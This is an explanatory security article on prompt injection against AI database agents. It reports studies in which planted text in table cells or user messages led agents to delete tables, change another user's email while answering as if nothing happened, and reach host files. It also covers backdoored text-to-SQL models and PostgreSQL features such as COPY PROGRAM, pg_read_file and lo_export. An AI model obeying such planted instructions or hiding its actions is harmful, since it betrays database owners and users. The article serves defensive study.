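# How prompt injection turns AI database agents into a route to file access and command execution, and why blocklists of SQL functions fall short

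## How does an AI database agent turn a question into SQL, and where can an attacker get in?

Most organisations keep their business records in relational databases, which store data in tables and run queries written in a language called SQL. A SQL agent lets people get answers from such a database without knowing SQL or asking a colleague who does. A language model writes the SQL, a tool runs it on the database, and the results return to the model, which may write more SQL before it answers. *Data Agents Under Attack* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists Databricks Genie, Snowflake Cortex and Google's BigQuery among the commercial platforms that now offer this kind of analysis, alongside several open-source frameworks.

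Whatever a language model reads can influence the SQL it writes, and some of what it reads comes from people the database's owner has no reason to trust. Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. *From Prompt Injections to SQL Injection Attacks* (Pedro, Carreira and colleagues, 2025) calls it prompt-to-SQL injection when the result is SQL that the application's owner did not intend to run. The paper studies harm within the database: stolen rows, altered records and deleted tables. But several database systems also have features that read files on the server or start programs there. A query that uses those features can give an attacker remote code execution (RCE), the ability to run programs of their choice on someone else's machine.

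### One question, from start to finish

Suppose a sales manager asks a company's chat assistant, "What were total sales by region last quarter?" LangChain's *Build a SQL agent*, a tutorial for a popular toolkit, shows how such an assistant typically finds the answer.

The application assembles a prompt. It opens with the developer's standing instructions, which in the tutorial ask for correct SQL, a small number of results and no statements that change data. The manager's question follows. The model does not yet know what tables exist, so it makes a tool call: it outputs the name of a tool and the arguments to pass to it, and ordinary program code does the rest. One tool lists the tables. Another returns the schema (the names and types of the columns) for whichever tables the model picks, together with three sample rows from each. The model can now write a query, perhaps this one:

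```sql
SELECT region, SUM(amount)
FROM orders
WHERE order_date >= '2026-07-01' AND order_date < '2026-10-01'
GROUP BY region;
```

This is one statement, meaning one complete command to the database. A SELECT statement fetches data, INSERT adds it, UPDATE changes it, and DROP removes objects such as tables. `SUM` is a function, which runs inside the statement that calls it. The distinction matters because a harmless-looking SELECT can call functions that do far more than add up a column.

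A validator, which is application code that accepts or rejects queries, may inspect the query before it reaches the database. A simple validator searches the text for forbidden words. A more careful one uses a parser to build a parse tree, the structured form of the query, with a node for each clause, expression and function call, such as `SUM(amount)`. Either kind can apply a blocklist, which names forbidden items and lets everything else pass, or an allowlist, which names permitted items and rejects everything else. *AgentNLQ* (2026), which presents a system for turning questions into SQL, describes a blocklist that stops nine kinds of statement, including INSERT, DELETE and DROP. The sales query would get past that list, as would any other SELECT, because none of its entries concerns functions.

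The LangChain tutorial includes a "query checker" that sends the SQL back to a model with a list of common mistakes to correct, such as mismatched data types or the wrong columns in a join. None of the listed mistakes concern security, so the checker is no substitute for a validator. The prompt also tells the agent not to change data, but nothing enforces that instruction, and the query tool passes along whatever SQL it receives. LangChain labels the tools as demonstrations and tells developers to add their own validation and narrow the database permissions, though it cautions that narrow permissions reduce the risk without removing it. The tutorial also shows how to make the agent pause until a person approves each query.

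A tool then runs the query. The tool may be part of the application or of an MCP server, a program that offers tools to AI applications through a common standard called the Model Context Protocol. *AgentNLQ* uses an MCP server. In either case, the tool connects to the database under a role, an account whose permissions determine what the query can do. The database returns a row for each region, the tool turns the rows into text, and the model reads that text and writes its answer. If the database returns an error instead, the model reads the error message and tries again.

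### Where outside text gets in

The obvious way in is the manager's message. If an attacker types it, the hostile text goes straight to the model, which is called direct prompt injection. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, introduced the concept of indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker leaves instructions in material that the model later reads while handling someone else's innocent request. They argued that feeding retrieved text to a model blurs the line between data and instructions, so processing an untrusted document becomes similar to running an untrusted program.

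A SQL agent reads a lot of such material. In an example from Wang and colleagues, an analyst asks for anomalies in fourth-quarter sales, and the agent draws on event logs and a policy document as well as tables. Inside the database, hostile text can sit in a table cell, the comment describing a column, or other metadata. The public can very often write to those cells. Pedro and colleagues built a test job board where any user could submit a job description, which the chatbot would later retrieve for other users. *Please Don't Kill My Vibe* (Summers, Mohammed and Wu, 2025) gives the case of a merchant who writes a product description that an agent later summarises.

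Even the sales question exposes the model to text written by outsiders, although its result holds only region names and totals, which leave them little room to write anything. Before the model wrote any SQL, the schema tool fetched three sample rows from the orders table, and those rows contain whatever customers typed into the order form. Other tool results can carry outside text too, such as database error messages, which sometimes quote the value that caused the error.

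A database row planted by an attacker can do more damage if the model can write another query after reading it. Pedro and colleagues compared two designs that LangChain offered at the time. The "SQL chain" allowed one query per question. LangChain appended the resulting rows to the text that held the instructions and the question, then asked the model to complete the answer. Hostile text in a row could falsify that answer but could not trigger another query. The "SQL agent" allowed several queries, so a planted row could lead the model to write a new statement that altered another user's record.

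*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025), which includes SQL agents among its case studies, classes any database whose contents other people can modify as an insecure source of input. It describes a variant in which generated code handles the rows and the model never sees them. This blocks prompt injection through stored data, but the agent can no longer judge whether its results answer the question. An attacker can still get in through the user's message.

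The attack doesn't require an accomplice. Wang and colleagues assume an attacker who cannot tamper with the model, the application's code, its policies or the database software. An outside supplier plants text, and an employee with no ill intent later asks an ordinary question.

### Whose credentials does the query use?

The attacker needs no database password because the agent already has one. In the experiments of Pedro and colleagues, the chatbot's connection could reach every table and run any type of statement. Their sample code logs in as `postgres`, by convention the name of PostgreSQL's superuser, a role that bypasses nearly all permission checks. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian (2026) point out in *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation* that the people chatting with it were outside web users with no direct access to the database. When the chatbot turned their messages into SQL, the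 database received properly authenticated queries and checked them against the chatbot's role, with no way to identify whose message had prompted them.

Security engineers call this kind of problem a confused deputy, in which a program misuses its privileges on behalf of someone who has fewer. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that language models are "inherently confusable" deputies, so a designer should picture the worst an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian instead argue that the model usually creates no new vulnerability and only carries the attacker's influence to a component that trusts it too much. That seems right, if incomplete, for SQL agents, because the powerful database role existed before anyone attached a model to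 it, and the model increased the number of people who could reach it.

A 2025 case involving Supabase, a company that hosts PostgreSQL databases, shows the same mismatch in an MCP server. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI security, relays a scenario from the firm General Analysis in which a developer asks a coding assistant to list the latest support tickets, which customers write. The assistant connects under a role that bypasses row-level security, the rules that limit which rows each user may see. Supabase's *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025) describes how instructions in those data fields could direct private data into a field that the attacker could read. Nobody ran a program on the server in this scenario. The role's permissions and the available tools limited the damage, so a role with wider permissions would have allowed more.

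### Why the cure for SQL injection does not carry over

The standard fix for SQL injection does not solve the problem for AI database agents. In classical SQL injection, an application builds a query by pasting a user's input into SQL text. The *SQL Injection Prevention Cheat Sheet* from the non-profit Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) gives the example of a page that looks up an account balance by customer name. If someone types SQL into the name field, the database runs it. The fix is a parameterised query. The developer writes the whole statement in advance, with a placeholder for the name, and the application sends the name separately. The database then treats whatever the visitor types only as a name to look up. This works very well, and David C notes that SQL injection has become rare in websites after a decade of breaches and better defaults.

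The guarantee depends on the statement being fixed. Even in ordinary applications, a placeholder can stand only for a value, so OWASP recommends an allowlist for table names, column names and sort order. In a SQL agent, the model chooses all of those, as well as the functions and the type of statement. Parameters could protect the two dates in the sales query, but the model would still write the rest of it.

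Parameterised queries offer little protection when the model writes the SQL statement itself, a limitation that some current guidance overlooks. OWASP's *LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling* recommends them for every database operation that involves a model's output, and *Reimagining Text-to-SQL* (2026), a survey of the field, lists them first among its countermeasures to malicious queries. The advice is sound when the model supplies only values, such as the region for a report whose SQL a developer has already written. When the model writes the statement, another recommendation on the same OWASP page, to treat the model as any other user, is more useful, because few administrators would let an arbitrary user run their own SQL under a privileged role.

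Confining the agent to queries that developers wrote beforehand could restore the old guarantee, but Summers and colleagues object that developers would then have to predict all the data that future tasks will need. People want SQL agents largely because they cannot predict this. Summers and colleagues also explain why prompts have no equivalent of the parameterised query. A syntactic remedy can work for SQL because SQL has a well-defined parser, whereas a language model has no clear separation between code and data. David C argues that prompt injection may never have a complete fix, because a model only ever predicts the next token (a fragment of text).

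### What has to go wrong for the worst outcome

Official records still classify the resulting flaws as SQL injection. One example is CVE-2026-25879, the public identifier (CVE) for a vulnerability in Langroid, an open-source framework for building applications on language models. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-25879* (2026), an entry from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, classifies it this way. The entry, whose description also appears in the US government's database as NVD's *CVE-2026-25879 Detail*, describes an agent that ran SQL from a model open to prompt injection, either through its direct input or through data returned to it. If the agent's database role had privileges to run programs or reach files, an attacker could remotely execute code on the database host. In response, Langroid's developers made a SELECT-only mode the default in version 0.63.0.

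The worst outcome, RCE, requires three conditions. The attacker must be able to steer the model into writing the harmful query. The query must reach the database unblocked, either because the validator has a gap or because nobody installed one. And the database role must have permission to use the feature the query depends on. If any condition is missing, the attempt fails, though the attacker may still be able to read or alter a great deal of data.

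People disagree about how much protection the database role provides. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* considers isolating SQL less necessary than isolating Python, because SQL is a specialised language with fewer ways to execute things and databases can restrict access rights. Those restrictions help only where someone has set them. The argument about the language is weaker still, because SQL can itself run programs under the kind of role in the Langroid entry. OWASP's August 2026 guidance, as summarised in Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026), tells designers to assume that attackers will eventually get past the model's instructions. On that assumption, the validator and the role have to provide the protection.

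## Can the model be relied on not to write harmful SQL?

On present evidence, the model can't be relied on not to write harmful SQL. The crude attacks of 2023 mostly fail against newer models, and in May 2026 one commercial agent refused all the SQL that researchers planted. But in other agents, running on strong recent models, planted SQL had some unauthorised effect in a quarter to a half of tests. The same model can resist attack in one application and fail to in another, and an attacker can usually try again. Developers can design an agent so that the model doesn't decide whether to write harmful SQL, but this makes the agent less useful.

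### The first experiments

Pedro and colleagues ran the first study of prompt-to-SQL injection in 2023 and presented it in 2025 at ICSE, a software engineering conference. The models they used have long been superseded, so the success rates they reported are out of date, but their explanation of why the attacks worked is less dated.

The test job board ran on PostgreSQL and used LangChain to connect to OpenAI's GPT-3.5. The researchers ran each of seven attacks 30 times against the SQL chain (one query per question) and the SQL agent (several queries), where the design allowed it. The table shows the share of runs that succeeded and the defences that later stopped each attack.

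| Attack | SQL chain | SQL agent | What stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete a table; no rules in the prompt | 100% | 100% | Narrower permissions |
| Change a record; no rules in the prompt | 100% | 100% | Narrower permissions |
| List a whole table; no rules in the prompt | 100% | 100% | Query rewriting, preloading |
| Delete a table although the prompt forbids it | 100% | 100% | Narrower permissions |
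| Read another user's data although the prompt forbids it | 100% | 100% | Query rewriting, preloading |
| Falsify an answer through planted text | 100% | 60% | Second model |
| Change a record through planted text | Not possible | 100% | Narrower permissions, second model |

The first three attacks involved no trickery. LangChain's default prompt didn't limit what users could request, so when a user asked the chatbot to delete a table, it did. It seems unfair to blame the model for this, since its prompt included no information about who the user was or what they were allowed to do.

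Pedro's team then added rules to the prompt. One told the model to write only SELECT statements and to output a refusal word if a user asked for anything else. Bluntly telling the model to ignore the rule failed, but a longer message with a made-up record of the model already complying succeeded in all 30 runs. Another rule restricted users to their own data. A request for someone else's email address returned nothing, because the model wrote a query with two contradictory conditions, but the model dropped the restriction when the attacker claimed to be that person. The team knew of no way to write a prompt that provably withstands every input.

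The last two attacks relied on text planted in a job description. One made the chatbot tell users there were no jobs. The other led the SQL agent to change a victim's email address, which would let the attacker take over the account, and then answer the original question as if nothing had happened.

Pedro's team repeated the attacks on six other models. Two of them, Guanaco and Tulu, made too many mistakes to run the SQL agent. On the five more capable models, every attack worked except the last, which failed on GPT-4. On Google's PaLM 2 and Meta's Llama 2, that last attack changed the email address, but then the model's answer revealed the attack or the model got stuck repeating the change. The team attributed this to the models' trouble with complicated instructions, not to any detection of the attack. If that is right, some early resistance came only from a lack of ability, and a more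 capable model might have carried out the attacker's instructions more smoothly.

### Four early defences

Pedro and colleagues tested their defences on an online bookshop with about two million reviews. Narrower database permissions stopped every attack that altered data. Query rewriting protected private rows by having a program parse the model's SQL and replace each sensitive table with a subquery that held only the current user's rows. A request for everyone's email addresses then returned only the attacker's own. Preloading put the user's data in the prompt so the model didn't need to query for it, but this uses tokens and suits only small amounts of data. None of the three defences added more than about two milliseconds on average.

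The fourth defence was a second model that read the query results and halted the process if it found signs of an attack. It caught both attacks that used planted text, and each check took about 0.4 seconds. But it is also a language model reading hostile text, so an attacker can try to deceive it, and the team regarded it as a partial remedy.

Together, the four defences stopped all seven attacks. The test was modest, because the same people designed the attacks and the defences. It also left out the worst outcome, since none of the attacks called a function that reads files or starts programs. Query rewriting would probably not have stopped such an attack, because it protects only the tables on a developer's list.

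### Planted SQL in 2026

A June 2026 study gives a better idea of how current agents behave. Wang and colleagues defined 14 attack techniques and used a language model to generate 25 versions of each, fitted to the table and column names of real databases. They ran these 350 attacks on four open-source agents (DataInterpreter, DB-GPT, DeepAnalyze and LAMBDA) and on Databricks Genie Code, a commercial service. Google's BigQuery agent runs only SQL, so they tested it with 275 of the attacks. They then repeated the full set on DB-GPT using three other models, for a total of 3,075 tests.

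Two of the techniques are directly relevant to harmful queries. In query injection, the attacker puts SQL in a table cell or column comment, and the agent may include it in its next query. In code injection, the attacker instead plants Python code or shell commands, which many of these agents can also run.

| Agent | Model | Query injection | Code injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| DB-GPT | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24% | 68% |
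| DB-GPT | Gemini 3 Flash | 24% | 44% |
| DB-GPT | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 44% | 48% |
| DB-GPT | GPT-5.2 | 48% | 16% |
| Four open-source agents, lowest to highest | Usual model for each | 0% to 48% | 16% to 68% |
| BigQuery | Google's own service | 24% | Not tested |
| Databricks Genie Code | Databricks' own service | 0% | 0% |

Databricks blocked all 50 hijacking attempts. Its refusals often cited the policy it had to follow, and Wang's team recommends keeping such a policy in the model's context throughout a session. But the same service accepted false information from planted documents in 80% of tests, so attackers could still influence its conclusions.

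A low score can also mean that an agent works poorly. DataInterpreter did well on many of the tests because it often failed to connect to the database. DeepAnalyze, the open-source agent that scored 0% for query injection, probably didn't get that score through good judgement, since it runs on a small model with weak safety training and accepted one kind of planted false rule in every test.

Changing the model made some attacks more successful and others less so. On DB-GPT, planted SQL succeeded 48% of the time with GPT-5.2 and 24% with DeepSeek, while planted code succeeded about a quarter as often with GPT-5.2 as with DeepSeek. Each rate comes from only 25 tests, so the SQL gap is 12 successes against 6, and chance could explain much of it. Averages across the six techniques meant to hijack the agent are more reliable. Those attacks succeeded 41% of the time with DeepSeek and still succeeded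 21% to 23% of the time with the other three models.

A model may also stop following the rules in its prompt as a session gets longer. One of those six techniques exploits this by filling a session with harmless requests until the security policy is a small part of the model's context, then asking for something the policy forbids. It worked in 12% of tests with Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.2, and in 44% with DeepSeek.

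Wang and colleagues counted any unauthorised effect of a hijacking attack as a success, even one confined to a single reply, so these percentages are not rates of remote code execution. For each open-source agent, they also recorded how far the effects spread in 150 hijacking tests. With DataInterpreter, 14 attacks reached the host machine, the network or files outside the agent's workspace, and some attacks of this kind set up scheduled tasks to keep repeating the attacker's actions. DB-GPT runs generated code in an isolated container, so no attacks got that far, and 17 were confined to the container. The agents could run Python as well as SQL, so the results do not show that SQL alone would have been enough.

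In another respect, the figures may be too low, because Wang's team fixed all the attacks in advance. A determined attacker would adjust them after seeing how an agent responded.

### Resistance in one application may not carry over

A paper from August describes tests that Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian ran in April 2026 on seven models in a concert ticket chatbot. The chatbot had a tool that fetched web addresses, and the attacks tried to make it fetch internal ones that only administrators should reach. This is the same kind of confused deputy problem that database agents have, although the tests didn't involve SQL.

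The models differed widely in how often they complied. Meta's Llama 3.3 complied in all ten trials of every direct attack. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 never complied. Gemini 3 Pro refused to probe the server for open ports but used an administrator's address to delete records in all ten trials. Prompts similar to those of Pedro's team failed on the newer models, though the pair did not try to improve them.

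GPT-5.2 had a perfect record in the ticket chatbot but let through almost half of the planted SQL in DB-GPT. The studies differ in too many ways for a strict comparison, but one plausible explanation is that a request for an internal administrator's address looks suspicious, while a fragment of SQL in a database looks like part of the work. A developer can't assume that a model's good record elsewhere will hold in a SQL agent.

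In a newer test of prompt rules, Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian added an allowlist of web addresses to the ticket chatbot's prompt and told the model to refuse all others. This stopped every direct attack on every model. When the instructions were planted in a concert review, the attack's success fell from five trials in ten to none with the open-weight model GPT-oss, but rose from six to ten with Llama. The rules failed to protect Llama, but they may not have caused the increase, because the planted text had also changed and now claimed that the allowlist had grown.

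### Malicious SQL learned in training

Even a model that never reads hostile text can write hostile SQL if someone has tampered with its training data. *On the Security Vulnerabilities of Text-to-SQL Models* (2022) considers an insider at a model supplier who adds a few examples to the data for fine-tuning (further training on a particular task). Each example pairs a trigger sentence with a malicious SQL command. The model may still do well on ordinary test questions, but it outputs the command when a prompt contains the trigger. The researchers planted such backdoors for three kinds of harm in a single model.

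A later attack, TrojanSQL, is harder to spot. According to the survey *Security of Language Models for Code* (2024), the model adds to the query the user wanted. It adds a condition that is always true, which cancels the query's restrictions, or a second query that fetches private data. TrojanSQL fits these additions to the question and the database schema, so the SQL remains valid. A small number of poisoned examples was enough for a high success rate.

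Ordinary testing is likely to miss a backdoor like this because the testers do not know the trigger. A filter for suspicious prompts may also miss it, since the trigger can be an innocent sentence. TrojanSQL targets data, but the same method could presumably teach a model to call a dangerous function. Far fewer people can tamper with training data than can write a product review, so this danger is less common, but it is still a reason to check the SQL itself, wherever the model came from.

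### Would better models solve the problem?

There is much more reason for optimism than there was a year ago. AI companies now publish attack success rates in system cards, which describe how they tested a model. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that attacks on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 failed in all 129 of the company's browser scenarios. In a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers given 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time, compared with 5.5% against Opus 4.8. Newer models have since come out, including Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, whose *System Card* (2026) Anthropic published on September 1.

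TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports OpenAI's figures from an August 2026 update. GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks, or one in 2,000, while indirect attacks succeeded 3.77% of the time, or about one in 27. A SQL agent is exposed to indirect attacks whenever it reads the results of a query.

Small percentages add up when an attacker can retry. If each attempt has the same probability *p* of success, and the attempts are independent, the probability that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is

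1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If attempts were independent, an attacker with a 3.77% chance of success per attempt would have a better than 50% chance of succeeding at least once in 19 attempts, and a 98% chance in 100. Real attempts are not independent, because a model that recognises one attack will often recognise similar ones. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that a single strong attack on an older model succeeded 4.7% of the time. Independent attempts would raise that to 38% after ten attempts and 99% after 100, but Gray Swan measured 33.6% and 63%. Assuming independence therefore overstates the risk, but a model that stopped about 95% of single attacks still failed in most cases when attacked 100 times.

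Results also depend heavily on where the model is working. VentureBeat, a technology news site, reports that Claude Opus 4.6 withstood 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface, attacks succeeded 17.8% of the time on one attempt and 78.6% by the 200th, or 57.1% with extra safeguards. For the later Opus 4.8, VentureBeat reports that 7.03% of single attempts succeeded in a coding environment, before safeguards. The attacks may have been stronger, so this doesn't mean the newer model was weaker. None of these figures is specific to SQL agents. The tests by Wang's team come closest, but they used models that are no longer the newest.

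Attackers can retry against a SQL agent. A user of a public chatbot can send another message. An outsider who plants text can put different versions in many rows, or in the databases of many companies, and each version is another attempt whenever an agent reads it. Repeated failures may alert whoever monitors the system, and the outsider may never find out which version came close. Anthropic still assumes persistence in one of its browser tests, which allows an adaptive attacker 100 attempts in each environment.

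Even a better model would also lack some of the information it needs, because whether a query is harmful often depends on who is asking and what the database's owner intended. A request to read a server file could come from an administrator doing routine maintenance or from a stranger using the same chat window. The Databricks results suggest that a clear policy helps, but unless the application identifies the user, the model has only the user's own claim to go on.

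Better models are worth having, and they may make attacks too much work for many people to bother with. But an attacker needs only one successful command to take over the database server, so a 2% failure rate that might be tolerable for wrong sales figures is too high for such commands.

### Designs that leave less to steer

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* accepts that models will sometimes obey attackers. It argues that agents should be designed so that once they have read untrusted text, that text cannot trigger a damaging action. The paper describes several ways to do this, all of which restrict what the agent can do.

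Fixed query templates give the strongest guarantee. A developer writes the queries in advance, and the model only picks one and fills in values such as a date or region. The results go to the user without passing back through the model, so text planted in the database can't influence it. A hostile user can still choose any template and any value, so each template must be safe for that user to run with any value.

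The drawback, according to the paper, is that most of the work shifts to the people who design the commands. A sales manager with templates for totals by region and by month could not ask which products customers return most often until someone wrote that query. This limit hardly matters for a help desk that answers the same 20 questions every day, but an analyst would run into it constantly.

Keeping query results away from the model, as *Design Patterns* suggests for SQL agents, gives up less functionality. A manager can still ask for a chart of the salary distribution in a department, which generated code draws from the rows. But the model cannot notice that a column was empty or that it misspelled a region, so it cannot correct its query. Much of an agent's advantage over a single query comes from such corrections.

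The separation has to cover everything that comes out of the database, including sample rows, column comments and error messages. Having the agent commit to a list of tool calls before it reads any data is not enough. *Design Patterns* acknowledges that planted text can still alter the inputs to later calls on the list. If one of those calls runs SQL, the planted text can therefore change the query.

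A second model can recover some of the lost ability. In a pattern that Willison proposed in 2023, a "quarantined" model with no tools reads the untrusted text. The main model, which can use tools, receives only a placeholder for the quarantined model's output. For instance, the quarantined model could summarise support tickets, and software could pass the summary straight to the user. An attacker might still falsify the summary. If the next query depends on what the tickets contain, developers have to limit the quarantined model's output to something that cannot carry instructions, such as a number or a yes or no.

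Of these designs, only templates protect against a hostile user, because in the others the user's question still shapes the SQL. Asking a person to approve every query might also work, but *Design Patterns* calls this impractical for SQL agents, because every question and every extra query adds another approval. People who approve queries all day also get tired and let unsafe ones through.

### Controlling where data can go

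Summers and colleagues propose letting agents keep writing any query while the database controls which data reaches the model, an approach they call data flow control. Administrators would set the policies once, and the database would enforce them for every agent, much as it already enforces access permissions.

Their prototype, FlowGuard, relies on provenance, meaning an account of which stored rows contributed to each row of a result. Suppose a result row comes from joining row *a*₁ to row *b*₁, joining *a*₁ to *b*₂, and adding up the two. Its provenance is

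*a*₁ × *b*₁ + *a*₁ × *b*₂

where × stands for a join and + for combining rows, as a total does. A policy is a test on the rows in this expression. To prevent prompt injection, each table gets an extra column that records whether a row is "sanitised", which means that a person or a program has checked it. Anything that users or agents write starts out as unsanitised. FlowGuard then removes every result row to which an unsanitised row contributed, before the model can read it.

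FlowGuard does this by rewriting the query, without the slow step of storing the full provenance. On queries from TPC-H, a standard database benchmark, it added almost no time in most cases. That experiment measured speed under a policy that set a minimum number of contributing rows, and included no attacks. It is still unknown whether the approach would stop a capable attacker.

Much depends on the sanitised column. Summers and colleagues suggest that a user could validate the row or that software could check it against a text pattern. But no known pattern reliably separates hostile text from innocent text, so the problem has moved from the model to the check. The policy is also blunt, and Summers and colleagues call it conservative. In the query for sales by region, each total may draw on thousands of orders. If one of those orders has not passed the check, FlowGuard drops the whole region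 from the result, even though a sum of money cannot carry instructions. A policy that tracked individual values instead of whole rows could avoid this but would be more complex.

PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* mentions Microsoft's FIDES, which blocks indirect prompt injection by using fixed rules to control how information flows through an agent. This has an advantage over training a model to refuse, because a rule that blocks an attack once will keep blocking it however often it is retried.

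Data flow control deals with what the model reads, so it does little about a user who types a hostile request. A FlowGuard policy also applies only to queries that refer to the tables it lists, so it can miss a query that calls a function to read a file on the server without referring to any table.

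## Which database features let SQL read files or run programs?

PostgreSQL, SQL Server and MySQL all let SQL read and write files on the database server, and PostgreSQL and SQL Server can also start programs there. Administrators use these features to import and export data and maintain the server. In a default installation, an ordinary account can use almost none of them. A PostgreSQL superuser can use all the installed features, and the equivalent account in SQL Server can enable any that are turned off. SQLite runs inside an application and has no accounts, so the developer's setup determines what its SQL can do.

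Developers often allow SQL agents to run only SELECT statements. This blocks features that have their own statement, but several of the features below are functions that a SELECT can call.

### Reading a file, writing a file and running a program

A database server runs under an operating system account. When SQL opens a file on the server or starts a program, the operating system normally checks that account's permissions, regardless of which database role sent the query. The role matters only beforehand, when the database decides whether to allow the attempt.

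Reading a file changes nothing on the server, but it can expose passwords and keys that open other systems, as well as the database's own storage files, which hold the contents of every table.

Running a program is much worse, because the attacker can do anything the server's operating system account can do. That account owns the database files, so the attacker also controls all the data, including tables the agent's role had no permission to access.

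Writing a file can lead to running a program, because computers act on what some files contain. A database server reads its configuration file when it starts, and that file can name libraries of compiled code to load. Web servers run scripts in certain folders, and operating systems run scheduled jobs listed in files. If the database server's account can write to one of these places, an attacker who can write a file may get a program to run later. *Server-Side Functions*, a page of the PostgreSQL manual, warns that a malicious user who can write server files could "easily parlay" this into becoming a superuser, for example by rewriting configuration files. The same user could also attack the rest of the file system without becoming a superuser first.

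### PostgreSQL's COPY statement

The PostgreSQL Global Development Group (2026) released PostgreSQL 19, the current version, on November 19. PostgreSQL's best-known route to the operating system is COPY, a statement that moves data in bulk between tables and files.

PostgreSQL's *COPY* describes three forms of the command. The safest sends data over the connection between the client and the server, and the server opens no files for the transfer. Any role with permission on the table can use this form. If the statement names a file, the server opens that file itself. If it names a program, the server runs the command through the operating system's shell and either loads the program's output into a table or sends the program rows from one. An administrator might use this last form to load a compressed file through a decompression program.

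The file and program forms are enabled by default in every standard installation, but only superusers and members of three special PostgreSQL roles can use them: `pg_read_server_files`, `pg_write_server_files` and `pg_execute_server_program`. Any other role gets a permission error. The operating system can add further limits. For instance, SELinux, a Linux security system, can restrict which programs the server may start.

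PostgreSQL's developers advise anyone who uses the program form to write a fixed command, or at least to keep user input out of it, because some characters have a special meaning in the shell. A SQL agent that can use this form cannot follow that advice, because the model writes the whole statement.

A SELECT can't contain a COPY statement, so a validator that accepts only SELECT statements will reject COPY. The validator has to check the type of the whole statement, because COPY can contain a SELECT whose results it exports. However, a SELECT can call a stored function that runs COPY. Someone must have created that function first, perhaps to let ordinary users load a particular file each night. PostgreSQL normally runs a function with the caller's permissions, but the function's creator can choose to have it run with their own. A function created by a superuser may therefore do things for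 an agent that the agent's role could not do directly.

`psql`, PostgreSQL's command-line client, has a similarly named `\copy` command that opens files on the client's machine with the permissions of whoever runs `psql`. `psql` also has a command that starts programs on that machine. An agent that connects through an ordinary database library can't use these commands, because the library sends only SQL. But if a developer builds the agent's query tool by passing the model's text to `psql`, the model can use them on the machine that runs the tool, even if its database role has few permissions.

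### PostgreSQL functions that open server files

PostgreSQL also has functions for looking at files on the server. `pg_read_file` returns the contents of a text file, and `pg_read_binary_file` does the same for any kind of file. `pg_ls_dir` lists a directory, and `pg_stat_file` gives a file's size and when it last changed. An administration tool can use these functions to show the server's logs to someone who has no login on the machine.

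All of these work inside an ordinary SELECT, just as `SUM` does in the query for sales by region. They come with every installation, and by default only superusers can call them. A superuser can let another role call one of them by granting that role the EXECUTE permission on the function.

The PostgreSQL manual warns that these functions bypass every permission check inside the database. A role allowed to run them could use the underlying file to read a table it otherwise has no access to. It could also read `pg_authid`, the table where PostgreSQL keeps authentication information for its roles.

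The manual is less clear about which other files such a role can read. One passage limits the role to the database's own directory and the log directory, unless it is a superuser or belongs to `pg_read_server_files`. The next paragraph warns that the role can read any file the server can read. In the PostgreSQL mailing list thread *File-Access functions by default not executable by predefined role "pg_read_server_files"*, a user reports this broader access and suggests that the documentation may be partly out of date. The difference matters little for the data in the database, because the database's own directory contains all of it.

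Some related functions are less dangerous. For instance, `pg_ls_logdir` lists the names, sizes and modification times of the server's log files, but not their contents. Members of `pg_monitor`, a role for monitoring tools, can call it without a further grant.

Two more functions handle large objects, which are bulky items such as images and documents that PostgreSQL stores outside ordinary table rows. `lo_import` copies a file from the server into the database as a large object, and `lo_export` copies a large object out to a file. Both work inside a SELECT, so a statement that looks like a request for data can write a file on the server. PostgreSQL's developers warn that writing files on the server could make someone a superuser.

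By default, only superusers can call `lo_import` and `lo_export`. The blog post *all your gucs in a row lo compat privileges* dates this restriction, in its present form, to PostgreSQL 11. It also reports that the restriction still applies when a compatibility setting turns off permission checks on individual large objects. A superuser can grant use of the functions to another role, but PostgreSQL's developers say that access to such a role needs to be guarded as carefully as access to a superuser.

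PostgreSQL's client library has import and export functions with the same names as the dangerous SQL functions, but the library's versions open files on the client's machine and need no special database permissions. Someone reading an application's code could easily confuse the two, but the dangerous ones appear in the SQL itself.

### Extensions, programming languages and libraries

Administrators can also add features to PostgreSQL by installing extensions, which are packages of functions, data types and other objects. Many require a superuser to install them, according to PostgreSQL's *CREATE EXTENSION*. The exceptions are extensions marked as trusted, which any role with permission to create objects in the current database can install. Installing an extension requires a separate statement, so a SELECT can't do it. Once an extension is installed, however, a SELECT can call its functions,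 subject to their permissions.

Some extensions exist to work with files. PostgreSQL's *adminpack*, included in versions up to 16, added functions for writing files on the server, mainly to let graphical administration tools manage logs remotely. Only superusers could call them by default.

Another extension, `file_fdw`, makes a server file or a program's output look like a table. Once an administrator has set up such a table, every query on it reads the file or runs the program again, and the SELECT contains no function call to reveal this. The person who defines the table chooses the file or program, so someone who can only query it can't substitute another. Defining such a table requires a superuser or a suitable predefined role. According to *Add default roles for file/program access*, the PostgreSQL developers' note on the change that introduced those roles, a superuser must first install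 the extension and grant the role permission to use it.

PostgreSQL also lets people write functions in general-purpose programming languages. It classifies each function language as trusted or untrusted. A trusted language gives users no access to data they wouldn't otherwise have, so ordinary users can safely write functions in it. PL/pgSQL, the standard language for stored functions, is trusted. PL/Python is untrusted, because a Python function can open files and start programs with all the permissions of the server's operating system account.

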